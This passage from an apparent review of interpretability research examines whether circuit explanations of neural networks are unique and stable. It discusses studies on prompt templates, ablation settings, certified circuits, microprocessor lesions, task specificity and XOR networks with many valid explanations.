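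The overlap is sometimes well above zero. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on small models trained on computer code, some of which had been trained to have very few nonzero weights. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other was to choose what follows "else" or "elif". When each circuit contained about 5.2% of all edges, the average Jaccard index between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. Two circuits of equal size with those values share about 35% to 62% of their edges, compared with about 5% for two random circuits of that size.

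One hope for sparse training was that it would force a model to merge its circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates did rise as the number of nonzero weights fell, but overlap between different tasks rose about as much, so the sparsest models may be reusing the same few parts for everything. Dense models from the same family had overlap scores between 0.37 and 0.42, in the upper part of the sparse models' range.

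All this depends on what makes a set of prompts one task. Wu and colleagues informally define a task as a collection of prompts that a person can handle with one algorithm, and infer that a model with several circuits for one task uses redundant algorithms. They also suggest defining a task as the samples that engage the same circuit, which would make a comprehensive circuit attainable by definition.

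### Different edges, same computation

If a mechanism can have more than one circuit, low overlap between two circuits doesn't show that their mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mechanism has just one circuit, using a sequence-copying task (predicting D after A B C D … A B C). They varied only how often the tokens occur in the training data, with four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed tokens according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

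The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But edges that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands, so the circuits were less specialized than their edges suggested. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also worked across bands. Repeated runs within a single band gave different circuits too, so Makou and colleagues suggest that a search like ACDC picks one member from a class of equally valid circuits. If either of two edges is enough, the search has to drop one of them, and a small change in the inputs can decide which.

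A test that could not detect specialization would have given the same result, so the study also used a task where specialization was real. Depending on a cue, a small transformer had to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorized table. In six trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same pipeline then found differences in both structure and function.

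The way circuits are tested can hide how they change with the wording of the prompt. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. This inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The extra connections make circuits with different selected connections nearly the same network during the test.

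Makou and colleagues also found structural differences without functional ones in a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, but there too they varied word frequency, not the templates. Their result therefore leaves open whether the two template groups found by Wu and colleagues share a mechanism, though it does show that low overlap between circuits can't settle the question. The missing experiment is to run each group's circuit on the other group's sentences. Wu and colleagues report such a swap in detail only for the senators and the teachers. Makou and colleagues note that their test could reliably detect only specialization worth at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, and that it can't detect specialization by token position or within a component.

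### Changing only the altered input

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studies protein language models, which treat a protein as a string of letters, one per amino acid. Proteins often contain two copies of a segment, sometimes with mutations. If a letter in one copy is hidden, the model can recover it from the other. ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) does this correctly 99% of the time for identical copies and 79% of the time for approximate ones.

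To find the circuit, an analyst needs an altered protein in which the second copy no longer helps. Pomerants and colleagues compared circuits from four ways of making one:

- Replace every letter in that copy with the amino acid that evolution most readily substitutes for it, so that KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG becomes RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA.
- Replace half of the letters with very dissimilar amino acids.
- Shuffle the letters.
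- Hide them all.

Substituting similar letters gave the smallest circuits at every level of faithfulness. These circuits were largely contained in the ones from the other methods, and they stayed faithful when tested against the other kinds of altered protein. This suggests that the extra components in the larger circuits came from a worse ranking and weren't doing more of the task, even though hiding letters deletes more information than substituting similar ones. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of method affects "circuit compactness more than the underlying mechanism".

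The choice of altered input had more effect on which individual neurons were selected. Of the neurons found with similar substitutes, 83% were also found with shuffling. The figure was 73.5% for neurons that Pomerants and colleagues had matched to biological concepts, such as a preference for chemically similar amino acids. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since the selection of neurons also varied between random samples of proteins.

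Several differences in design could explain why these circuits agree so much better than those of Wu and colleagues. Pomerants and colleagues counted whole attention heads and MLP blocks, about 1,200 units in ESM-3, and their circuits include almost every MLP block. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so circuits made of edges can differ in many more ways. Pomerants and colleagues also averaged over 500 pairs of inputs instead of using one sentence, and they measured how much of one circuit another contains. A circuit of 100 components inside one of 200 is fully contained, but the Jaccard index of the two is only 0.5.

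The most important difference is probably which half of the pair changed. All four altered proteins remove the same information, the match with the second copy, from the same original, whereas a new template changes the original itself. Pomerants and colleagues also changed the originals, in a separate comparison, and this did change the circuits they found. Circuits found on identical repeats, natural or synthetic, used about 14% of components and didn't fully recover performance on approximate repeats. The circuit found on approximate repeats used about 17% and worked on both kinds. An analyst who had studied only identical repeats would therefore have missed components that the model needs for approximate ones.

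### Varying seven choices at once

The studies so far vary one choice and hold the rest fixed, but two analysts working separately could make every choice differently. Mahale (2026, *Explanation Multiplicity*) asks how often they would reach different conclusions. The paper is a single-author preprint dated 12 August 2026 that names no journal or conference. Its motivation is legal, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's general logic, and a circuit is an obvious candidate for that documentation.

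Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. He varied the search objective, the ablation method, the altered inputs, the metric, the rule that sets circuit size, the prompt variant and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from published code. One search objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a result, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the size rule.

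A fixed program that used no language model then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly uses (early, middle or late) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale also wrote versions at other levels of detail and for a different reader, and none was stable enough to meet his criterion. The flip rate, which is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations yield different statements, was 73.2% for the main version. The most common statement covered 41.1% of combinations, below the 80% that Mahale set as his loosest requirement for filing a claim with a regulator. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges by the Jaccard index, and the mean was 14%.

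| Choice held fixed | Flip rate that remains |
|---|---|
| none | 73.2% |
| metric | 59.4% |
| ablation method | 70.1% |
| search objective | 70.2% |
| size rule | 70.7% |
| altered inputs | 70.9% |
| prompt variant | 72.3% |
| random seed | 73.1% |

No single choice accounts for the disagreement. The prompt variant hardly matters in Mahale's results, which seems to conflict with the results on templates. But Mahale tried only two variants, and a claim about early or late layers can stay the same while most of the circuit's edges change.

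Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. The size rule often picked an extreme, choosing 10 edges for 2,492 circuits and 10,000 edges for 2,067. Mahale's two most common statements were "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse", which he calls contradictory. His counts imply that every circuit with 5,000 edges or more received the first statement, and that most of the 10-edge circuits received the second. The ten strongest edges can lie near the output while most of a large circuit lies earlier, so both statements can be true of one network. Holding size fixed lowers the flip rate from 73.2% to 27.5%, a bigger drop than in any row of the table, but more than a quarter of pairs still disagree.

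Mahale compared these rates with those of random circuits of matching sizes. With size held fixed, random circuits flip on 42.3% of pairs and discovered ones on 27.5%, so the search finds real structure. Mahale says he isn't claiming that discovered circuits are no better than random. Pooled over all sizes, random circuits look more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7%, but only because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs and so always gets the same statement.

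Mahale also addresses the possibility that the circuits differ only in their edges, as in Makou and colleagues' experiments. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.015. He concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the circuits hardly do the task. Average accuracy at a given circuit size ranged from 51% to 95%, and choosing between two names at random gives 50%. If two circuits are close to guessing, the prompts one gets right will be unrelated to the prompts the other gets right, whatever mechanism the full network uses. For the most accurate circuits, kappa depends on a few errors. Makou and colleagues claim that circuits are interchangeable if they perform the task well, so a fair test would compare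 only circuits that do.

Mahale lists several other limits. The study covers one model and one task, and he had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but hadn't run it. The size rule discarded combinations unevenly, rejecting 0.3% under one metric and 77.9% under another, so one of the four metrics supplies 52% of the results. The software he used doesn't offer optimal ablation, so he calls his flip rate a lower bound. That doesn't follow, because adding combinations that mostly agreed with the most common statement would lower the rate.

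### Components that survive changes to the dataset

One response to this instability is to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on a few particular examples. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example in the dataset with probability $p$, run an ordinary circuit search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share. All other components are undecided and are left out of the circuit.

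The guarantee comes from a short argument. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples by adding, removing or replacing them. This can affect a run only if at least one of the changed examples survives the deletion, which has probability $1 - p^r$. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most that much. It keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq \tfrac12$, so the largest number of changes covered is

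$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues use 50 images per class, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. One changed image can lower a vote share of 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority, but two could lower it to 0.31. The guarantee therefore covers only one changed image in 50. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the vote shares are estimates.

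Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but their proof covers only the majority vote. A component whose share of the vote falls to 0.55 still has a majority but is far below 0.95, so certifying again on the changed dataset could leave it undecided.

For GPT-2 small, the guarantees cover between 8 and 59 changes to a dataset of 100 prompts. The larger figures require deleting each prompt with 99% probability, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. More than a third of the runs would then have no prompts, so the largest figures should be read cautiously.

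The certified circuits are smaller than ordinary ones. On IOI, they reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary circuits. When Anani and colleagues tested IOI circuits on longer prompts with distracting clauses, the certified circuit needed 48.7% of the edges to reach its best accuracy, almost four times as many as on the original prompts, and the ordinary one needed 80%.

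The gains in accuracy on images are harder to interpret. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that does so much better than the network it came from also isn't reproducing that network's behavior.

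The guarantee also doesn't cover the variation that Wu and colleagues studied, because rewriting 100 prompts in a new template replaces all 100, more than the largest certificate allows. Anani and colleagues describe the guarantees as relative to a particular dataset and kind of change.

Suppose a network uses one set of edges for template A and a separate set for template B. If every prompt follows template A, the edges for A appear in nearly every run and are certified. If half the prompts follow each template and each run sees a single prompt, each edge in either set appears in only about half the runs. All of these edges are then undecided, so the certified circuit contains neither set.

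## The behavior: lesions in a microprocessor and in language models

The experiments so far measured one behavior at a time. Such a test can't distinguish a component that matters only to that behavior from one that matters to nearly everything the network does. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this kind of inference on a microprocessor, whose parts engineers already understood.

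### Three games on one chip

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari game console. The Visual6502 project photographed the bare silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviors. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on for the whole run, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

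| Games that the damage stops | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| all three | 1,560 |
| two | 200 |
| one | 186 |
| none | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the 186 are parts for particular games, such as a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor. The chip reads an instruction from memory, carries it out and goes on to the next, and the games differ only in the instructions and data they supply. The transistors make up small circuits, such as one-bit adders, that serve these instructions.

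A hypothetical example shows how part of an adder can look specific to Donkey Kong. The chip adds numbers in binary, and each digit position passes a carry to the next. Suppose the damage leaves the carry from the eights position stuck at 0. Then 3 + 4 still gives 7, because nothing carries there, but 8 + 8 gives 0 instead of 16. If only Donkey Kong happens to do a sum like 8 + 8 before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails. Another game could easily need the same carry.

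Testing a fourth game could shorten the lists of transistors that every game needs, that no game needs, and that Donkey Kong alone needs, but not lengthen them. A longer test would change the lists too. The games only had to boot, and the simulator was too slow to play them, so a transistor that matters only after the player's first jump counts as unnecessary. The kind of damage was also a choice, much like a baseline, since holding a transistor off instead of on might stop different games.

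### What the lesions establish

The lesions do establish a causal fact. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus of the patient H.M., he had severe trouble forming new memories, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* counts the causal link as the main strength of such inferences, but warns that a patient's brain may have had other problems before the damage. The simulated chip avoids this problem because the two runs differ only in a single transistor. If Donkey Kong boots in one run and not in the other, the transistor made the difference.

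Each of the 186 transistors is therefore necessary for one game and unnecessary for the other two, given this kind of damage and this test. The mistake is to infer what a transistor does from the fact that it is necessary for Donkey Kong.

Neuroscientists often look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs ability A but not B, while damage to another region does the reverse. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* notes doubts about how reliable this method is. On the chip, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and one that only Space Invaders needs would form a perfect double dissociation, even though neither transistor is specialized for a game.

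The 1,565 transistors whose loss did not stop any game may still do useful work that other transistors duplicate. Mueller (2024) calls this overdetermination in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*.

The counts also show how little a single behavior reveals. All three games need 1,560 of the same transistors, and no game needs more than 1,946, so at least 80% of the transistors that any one game needs are common to all three. A researcher who tested only Donkey Kong would find many necessary transistors, most of them general-purpose, but could not tell which ones were.

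### Necessity and specificity across six tasks

Li and Subramani ran a similar comparison on language models. Their six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's color, and the easy and hard halves of a set of school science questions. The five models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these sets. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which they call components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

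Removing any large set of parts hurts a model, so they compared each circuit with a random set of the same size, drawn from outside the circuit and containing the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the random set ablated} - \text{accuracy with the circuit ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

The measure of specificity uses $\Delta_A^B$, the number of percentage points that accuracy on task $A$ falls when they ablate the circuit for task $B$:

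$$\text{specificity gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose a model answers 100% of addition problems correctly when intact, 85% with a random set ablated, and 25% with the addition circuit ablated. Necessity is then 0.60. If ablating the other five circuits lowers addition accuracy by an average of 74 points, the specificity gap is only 75 − 74 = 1 point. The addition circuit matters a great deal for addition, but the other tasks' circuits matter almost as much on average.

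This is close to what Li and Subramani found for components. The table averages the results of both their scoring formulas over tasks and models. One formula follows gradients along a path, much as Wu and colleagues did, and the other, relevance patching, uses a single modified gradient.

| Parts | Scoring formula | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
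|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks | gradients along a path | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| heads and MLP blocks | relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | gradients along a path | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Across pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation correlate at 0.97 for components and at least 0.80 for neurons. The number of parts in the circuit matters more than the baseline. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the specificity gaps under zero ablation shrank to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

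### Why the component circuits look alike

Most of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and under the path-based formula its circuit for addition consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads. In the Gemma models, the circuits for any two tasks have a Jaccard index of at least 0.62, and those for true-or-false logic and IOI are identical. Such a circuit is close to a list of the model's MLP blocks, which, unsurprisingly, every task needs.

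The circuit contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for a random control set. The control set therefore can't match the circuit's mix of components, so this model's necessity score must partly reflect the difference between losing MLP blocks and losing attention heads.

The specificity gap could also be near zero if every ablation pushed accuracy to its floor. Li and Subramani's next experiment reduces this worry. They kept only the components that appear in every prompt's circuit, then split each pair of circuits into components shared by both tasks and components unique to one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components unique to one task generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. But ablating those unique to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so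 a specific component circuit can exist, and the test can find it.

These results bear on the common inference in circuit research that a model solves two tasks with the same algorithm if their circuits share many parts. Li and Subramani cite work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about colored objects. The overlap could also arise because every task uses those heads, and comparing only two tasks can't rule that out. Li and Subramani add that heavy sharing need not be a defect of the circuits, since training may favor parts that many behaviors can reuse.

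### Smaller parts are more specific

Neuron circuits are much more specific to a task than component circuits, but they vary from prompt to prompt. A task's neuron circuit covers about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit, compared with roughly 80–90% for components. Neither neurons nor components give a circuit that is both stable within a task and specific to it, at least in models of this size. All the tasks have short answers, so the pattern could differ for longer or multi-step work.

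Of the neuron circuits, only the one for IOI can be ablated without changing accuracy. An experiment by Li and Subramani on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. They repeated the analysis with features from sparse autoencoders and found 256 that recur in at least half of the IOI prompts. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the highest-scoring features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that pick the name differ from prompt to prompt. Averaging over prompts had selected the parts that respond to the prompts' shared wording.

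Other recent studies find more specificity. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates only five attention heads per capability, such as mathematics, writing code or rhyming, across five model variants. This substantially reduces performance on the capability but leaves general language ability largely intact. The same heads also matter on other datasets that test the same capability. Some models have a few "universal heads" that affect several tasks. The disagreement with Li and Subramani may come mostly from what each study removed, since five heads are a far smaller part of a model than most of its MLP blocks.

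*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons for each of 46 tasks, ablates them, and tests the models on the other 45, which gives 2,070 pairs of tasks. Ablating neurons selected for a language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly, while without the neurons selected for physical reasoning, they wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. With this many tasks, a researcher can say that the language neurons serve language in general, which is better supported than naming the task used to select them.

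### From mattering to computing

Specificity rules out some bad descriptions, but a perfectly specific part can still have the wrong label. We can apply the specificity gap to the chip by scoring each game 100% if it boots and 0% if it doesn't. Removing a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs lowers Donkey Kong's score by 100 points, while removing transistors that only the other games need lowers it by 0. The gap is 100 points, the largest possible, even though the transistor may belong to an adder.

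Ablating a component directly tests whether it matters for task T, because it shows what happens to T when the component is removed. The claim that the component computes T is about which inputs it takes, what it does with them and what later parts do with the result, so testing it requires experiments that control or read the component's inputs and outputs.

The simplest such experiment on the chip is to choose which program it runs. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would be far more informative if they could control the exact code the chip was running. With the stuck carry, programs that only copy numbers or repeatedly add 3 and 4 would run normally, but one that adds 8 and 8 would fail. These results would point to the carry and let us predict that untested games will fail if they need it before the first frame, whereas the label "Donkey Kong transistor" gives no basis for predictions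 about other games.

In Li and Subramani's case study of Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in the circuits for all six tasks, 14 of them MLP blocks and three of them attention heads. One of the heads sends 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values and operators in logic problems, and 47% to the names in IOI sentences. Someone who studied only IOI might have called it a name-reading head, but across the tasks it looks more like a head that attends to whatever the current question is about. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary, and they didn't test what the head passes on.

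Another option is to explain the activation of the part itself instead of the model's final answer. Mueller does this for a feature that helps Pythia 70M continue a numbered list, predicting 4 after 1, 2 and 3. An earlier circuit for this behavior included the feature but nothing that fed into it, so it didn't show how the model builds the feature. When the same search was applied to the feature's activation, it found in the first layer detectors for particular numbers, then detectors for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The inputs also suggested that the feature responds mainly to numbers, although the earlier work had described it as a general mechanism for succession.

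The original search missed these parts because dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In an example that Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if no boulder had fallen. Similarly, a part can affect a feature that matters to the answer, even though ablating the part doesn't change the answer. A drawback of the new measure is that it also picks up details of the dataset. Mueller's circuit includes features that respond to numbers inside citations, probably because many of the prompts contained them.

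The most direct test of what a part computes is an interchange intervention. If a wire on the chip holds the carry out of the eights position, copying its value from 8 + 8 into a run of 3 + 4 should add 16 to the result and give 23. Damage to any part of the adder could make 3 + 4 come out wrong, but very few parts would make it come out as exactly 23. Only someone who already has an account of binary addition in mind could make this prediction. Jonas and Kording say much the same of their chip, that they could have searched for adders if they had known it contained them.

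## The candidate algorithm: XOR networks that fit several algorithms at once

An interchange intervention tests only the proposed algorithm. A perfect score doesn't rule out other algorithms, and in a large model nobody can test them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations and test each one.

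The main example is a network that computes XOR (exclusive or). It takes two bits, A and B, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron.

### Two ways to search

An explanation in this sense consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where each of its steps happens. Researchers can look for either one first.

In a circuit-first search, the analyst lists the subnetworks that connect the inputs to the output and runs each one with the rest of the network deleted, which amounts to zero ablation. A circuit passes if it gives the same answer as the full network on every input. The analyst then interprets each neuron in the circuit by choosing a threshold and reading activations above it as 1 and below it as 0. An interpretation passes if every neuron's value equals the output of some logic gate applied to the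 values of the neurons that feed it.

In an algorithm-first search, the analyst writes down a formula for XOR, assigns its intermediate steps to neurons, and runs interchange interventions. XOR has only four possible inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source, so IIA can be computed exactly. An assignment, or mapping, passes if IIA is 1 for every intermediate variable. Méloux and colleagues count only "minimal" mappings, so nested versions of one mapping don't count separately.

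| Search | What passes | Pass mark | Number in the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| circuit first | circuits | the network's answer on every input | 85 |
| circuit first | interpretations of a circuit | every neuron acts as a logic gate | 535.8 per circuit, on average |
| algorithm first | mappings | IIA of 1 for every intermediate variable | 159, for two formulas |

Multiplying the first two counts gives 45,543 interpreted circuits. The 159 mappings come from only two formulas, which Méloux and colleagues chose by hand, and each formula passed in several places. A network with three layers of computation could implement 56 formulas for XOR built from AND, OR and negation, so they could have tried many others.

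Nothing an analyst might want to identify (the circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm or its location) was unique. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they involve different algorithms for the same behavior or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, most of the explanations they found are incompatible with each other.

### Where the extra explanations come from

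An appendix lists the explanations for another XOR network of the same size. That network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total, and one of the sparsest circuits has 24 interpretations.

Some of the 24 interpretations differ only in where the analyst puts a threshold. Two of the three neurons in the first hidden layer, neurons 1 and 2, are most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are. Neuron 1 represents "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 and "neither" with a threshold of 0.321. Neuron 2 can also be read either way. XOR requires both pieces of information, so the analyst can read neuron 1 as "not both" and neuron 2 as "neither", or the other way round. Half of the 24 interpretations make each choice. A variable with three values, the number of inputs that are 1, would describe both neurons without a threshold,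 but the study is limited to variables with two values.

Other interpretations differ only on combinations of values that no input produces. One neuron in the second layer can be interpreted as an OR gate on "not both" and "neither", or as a copy of "not both". These labels disagree only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false. The circuit-first check uses only activations from real inputs, so it can't distinguish the labels. An interchange intervention could, because copying the value for "neither" from the input (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) creates that combination.

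Only four of the 56 formulas pass the interchange test on this network, with 12 mappings in total. All 12 assign "both", or its negation, to neuron 2. The circuit-first search allowed it to be assigned to either neuron 1 or neuron 2, so interchange interventions removed one ambiguity, although they ran on the full network and not on the pruned circuit.

Two of the four formulas that pass are

$$(A \lor B) \land \neg(A \land B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big)$$

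The left formula means "at least one, and not both", where neuron 2 stands for "not both" and neuron 3 for "at least one". The right formula means "not (both or neither)", where neuron 2 stands for "both" and neuron 3 for "neither".

Suppose an analyst runs the network on (0, 0) and copies in neuron 3's activation from (0, 1). Under the left formula, "at least one" becomes 1 and "not both" is already 1, so the answer should be 1. Under the right formula, "neither" becomes 0 and "both" is already 0, so the answer should again be 1. The predictions match for every pair of inputs. If the swapped neuron comes from a source $s$ and everything else from a base $b$, they are

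$$(A \lor B)_s \land \neg(A \land B)_b \;=\; \neg\big((A \land B)_b \lor \neg(A \lor B)_s\big)$$

The two formulas are the same algorithm with 0 and 1 swapped in its intermediate variables, so no interchange intervention can separate them. Counting them as two explanations exaggerates the problem. The other two formulas that pass have an extra variable in the second layer. One of them computes XOR in full and then checks again that at least one input is 1.

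The choice of algorithm can matter more than this. The formula $(A \land \neg B) \lor (\neg A \land B)$, or "only A, or only B", has different intermediate variables from the two above. Suppose a hand-built network has neurons that are always 0 or 1. The first layer contains "at least one", "both" and a copy of A. The second layer contains two neurons that can fire only if "at least one" is 1 and "both" is 0. In that case, one fires if the copy of A is 1, and the other fires if it is 0. The output is 1 if either neuron fires.

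Swapping "at least one" or "both" in the first layer always gives the answer that the formula "at least one, and not both" predicts, because exactly one second-layer neuron fires when "at least one" is true and "both" is false. Swapping the second-layer neurons always gives the answer that "only A, or only B" predicts. Both formulas therefore have an IIA of 1 on the same network, although they share no intermediate variables. Each correctly describes one layer, and a fuller algorithm would include both, but IIA doesn't penalize omissions.

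### Wider layers, more tasks, better training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on many networks, varying the random seed, the network size and the logic gates to be learned. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are undercounts, since the search considered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

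Part of this growth comes from counting circuits separately when they differ only in connections that don't affect the answer. If ten connections can be removed in any combination without changing the answer, they turn one passing circuit into 1,024. A large number of perfect circuits can therefore mean that much of the network is idle, rather than that it holds many rival mechanisms.

Training the network on more tasks has the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, but the change beyond that was not statistically significant. They had expected the number to fall because a network with more tasks should use its activations more efficiently and may rely on a smaller part of itself for each task.

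Better training did little to reduce the number of competing explanations. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The noise made no significant difference to the algorithm-first search, in which an average of about 2.7 algorithms passed per network, with about 10 mappings in total. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms but did not change the number of mappings per algorithm. Even some untrained networks that computed a gate by chance had several explanations.

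The numbers in the hundreds of thousands come from the circuit-first search, which tests interpretations only on activations that occur naturally. The algorithm-first search, which uses interchange interventions, typically finds a handful of algorithms rather than one for a network of this size.

### Larger models

Méloux and colleagues tried to show that the problem isn't limited to tiny networks. They trained a larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST images. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons and an output. They extracted the part from the first three-neuron layer onwards and searched it for circuits, using the activations that real images produce there. They found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any perfect circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits if it has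 any.

The argument is sound, but the part they searched is about as small as the XOR networks, and the narrow layers are there by design. The test also covers only circuits and doesn't show that several algorithms fit a larger network.

In language models, the evidence is also mainly about location. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets. The questions need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the neurons' activations from the simpler question of which country the tower is in often makes the model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Copying all 12 activations made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B.

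The whole group was rarely necessary. Among the questions where the whole group could change the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on 3 of 10 in the Qwen model, 7 of 10 in the Llama model and 7 of 8 in the Gemma model. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in the right answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

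However, two sets of neurons can both change an answer without doing the same job. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85–92% of the right answer's lead in the median case, which suggests that much of the effect is simply disruption. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the two answers' scores and did not check what the model then wrote.

Yavuz cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. All were sparse and faithful, and one had no indispensable edge. Mahale's analysis settings also yielded 3,218 distinct circuits for one task, though many barely performed it.

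None of these studies lists the candidate algorithms, because nobody knows how to do that for a language model. The trends in the small networks don't settle whether large models have the same problem, because wider layers increased the number of explanations and more tasks reduced it, and large models have both wide layers and many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but say that anyone who believes so has to show why.

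### Choosing the sparsest explanation

Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation in their experiments by choosing the smallest one that passed. They also ask why an analyst should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

In their appendix, the circuit with 24 interpretations is already one of the 12 sparsest in its network, and all 24 use the same neurons, so circuit size can't separate them. The smallest sets also tie in the language models. For a question about *The Lion King*, Yavuz lists four subsets of four neurons, the smallest size that changed the Qwen model's answer. All four subsets contain the same two neurons. The neurons that tied sets share may be a better guide than any one set.

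For algorithms, the ranking depends on what counts as one step. The formula "at least one, and not both" uses four operations (two ANDs, an OR and a negation), while "not (both or neither)" uses five because it has two negations. But if the analyst allows gates with a built-in negation, such as NOR (true only if both inputs are 0), each formula has three gates. So the tie-breaker's result depends on the analyst's list of basic gates, even though the two formulas are one algorithm with its labels exchanged.

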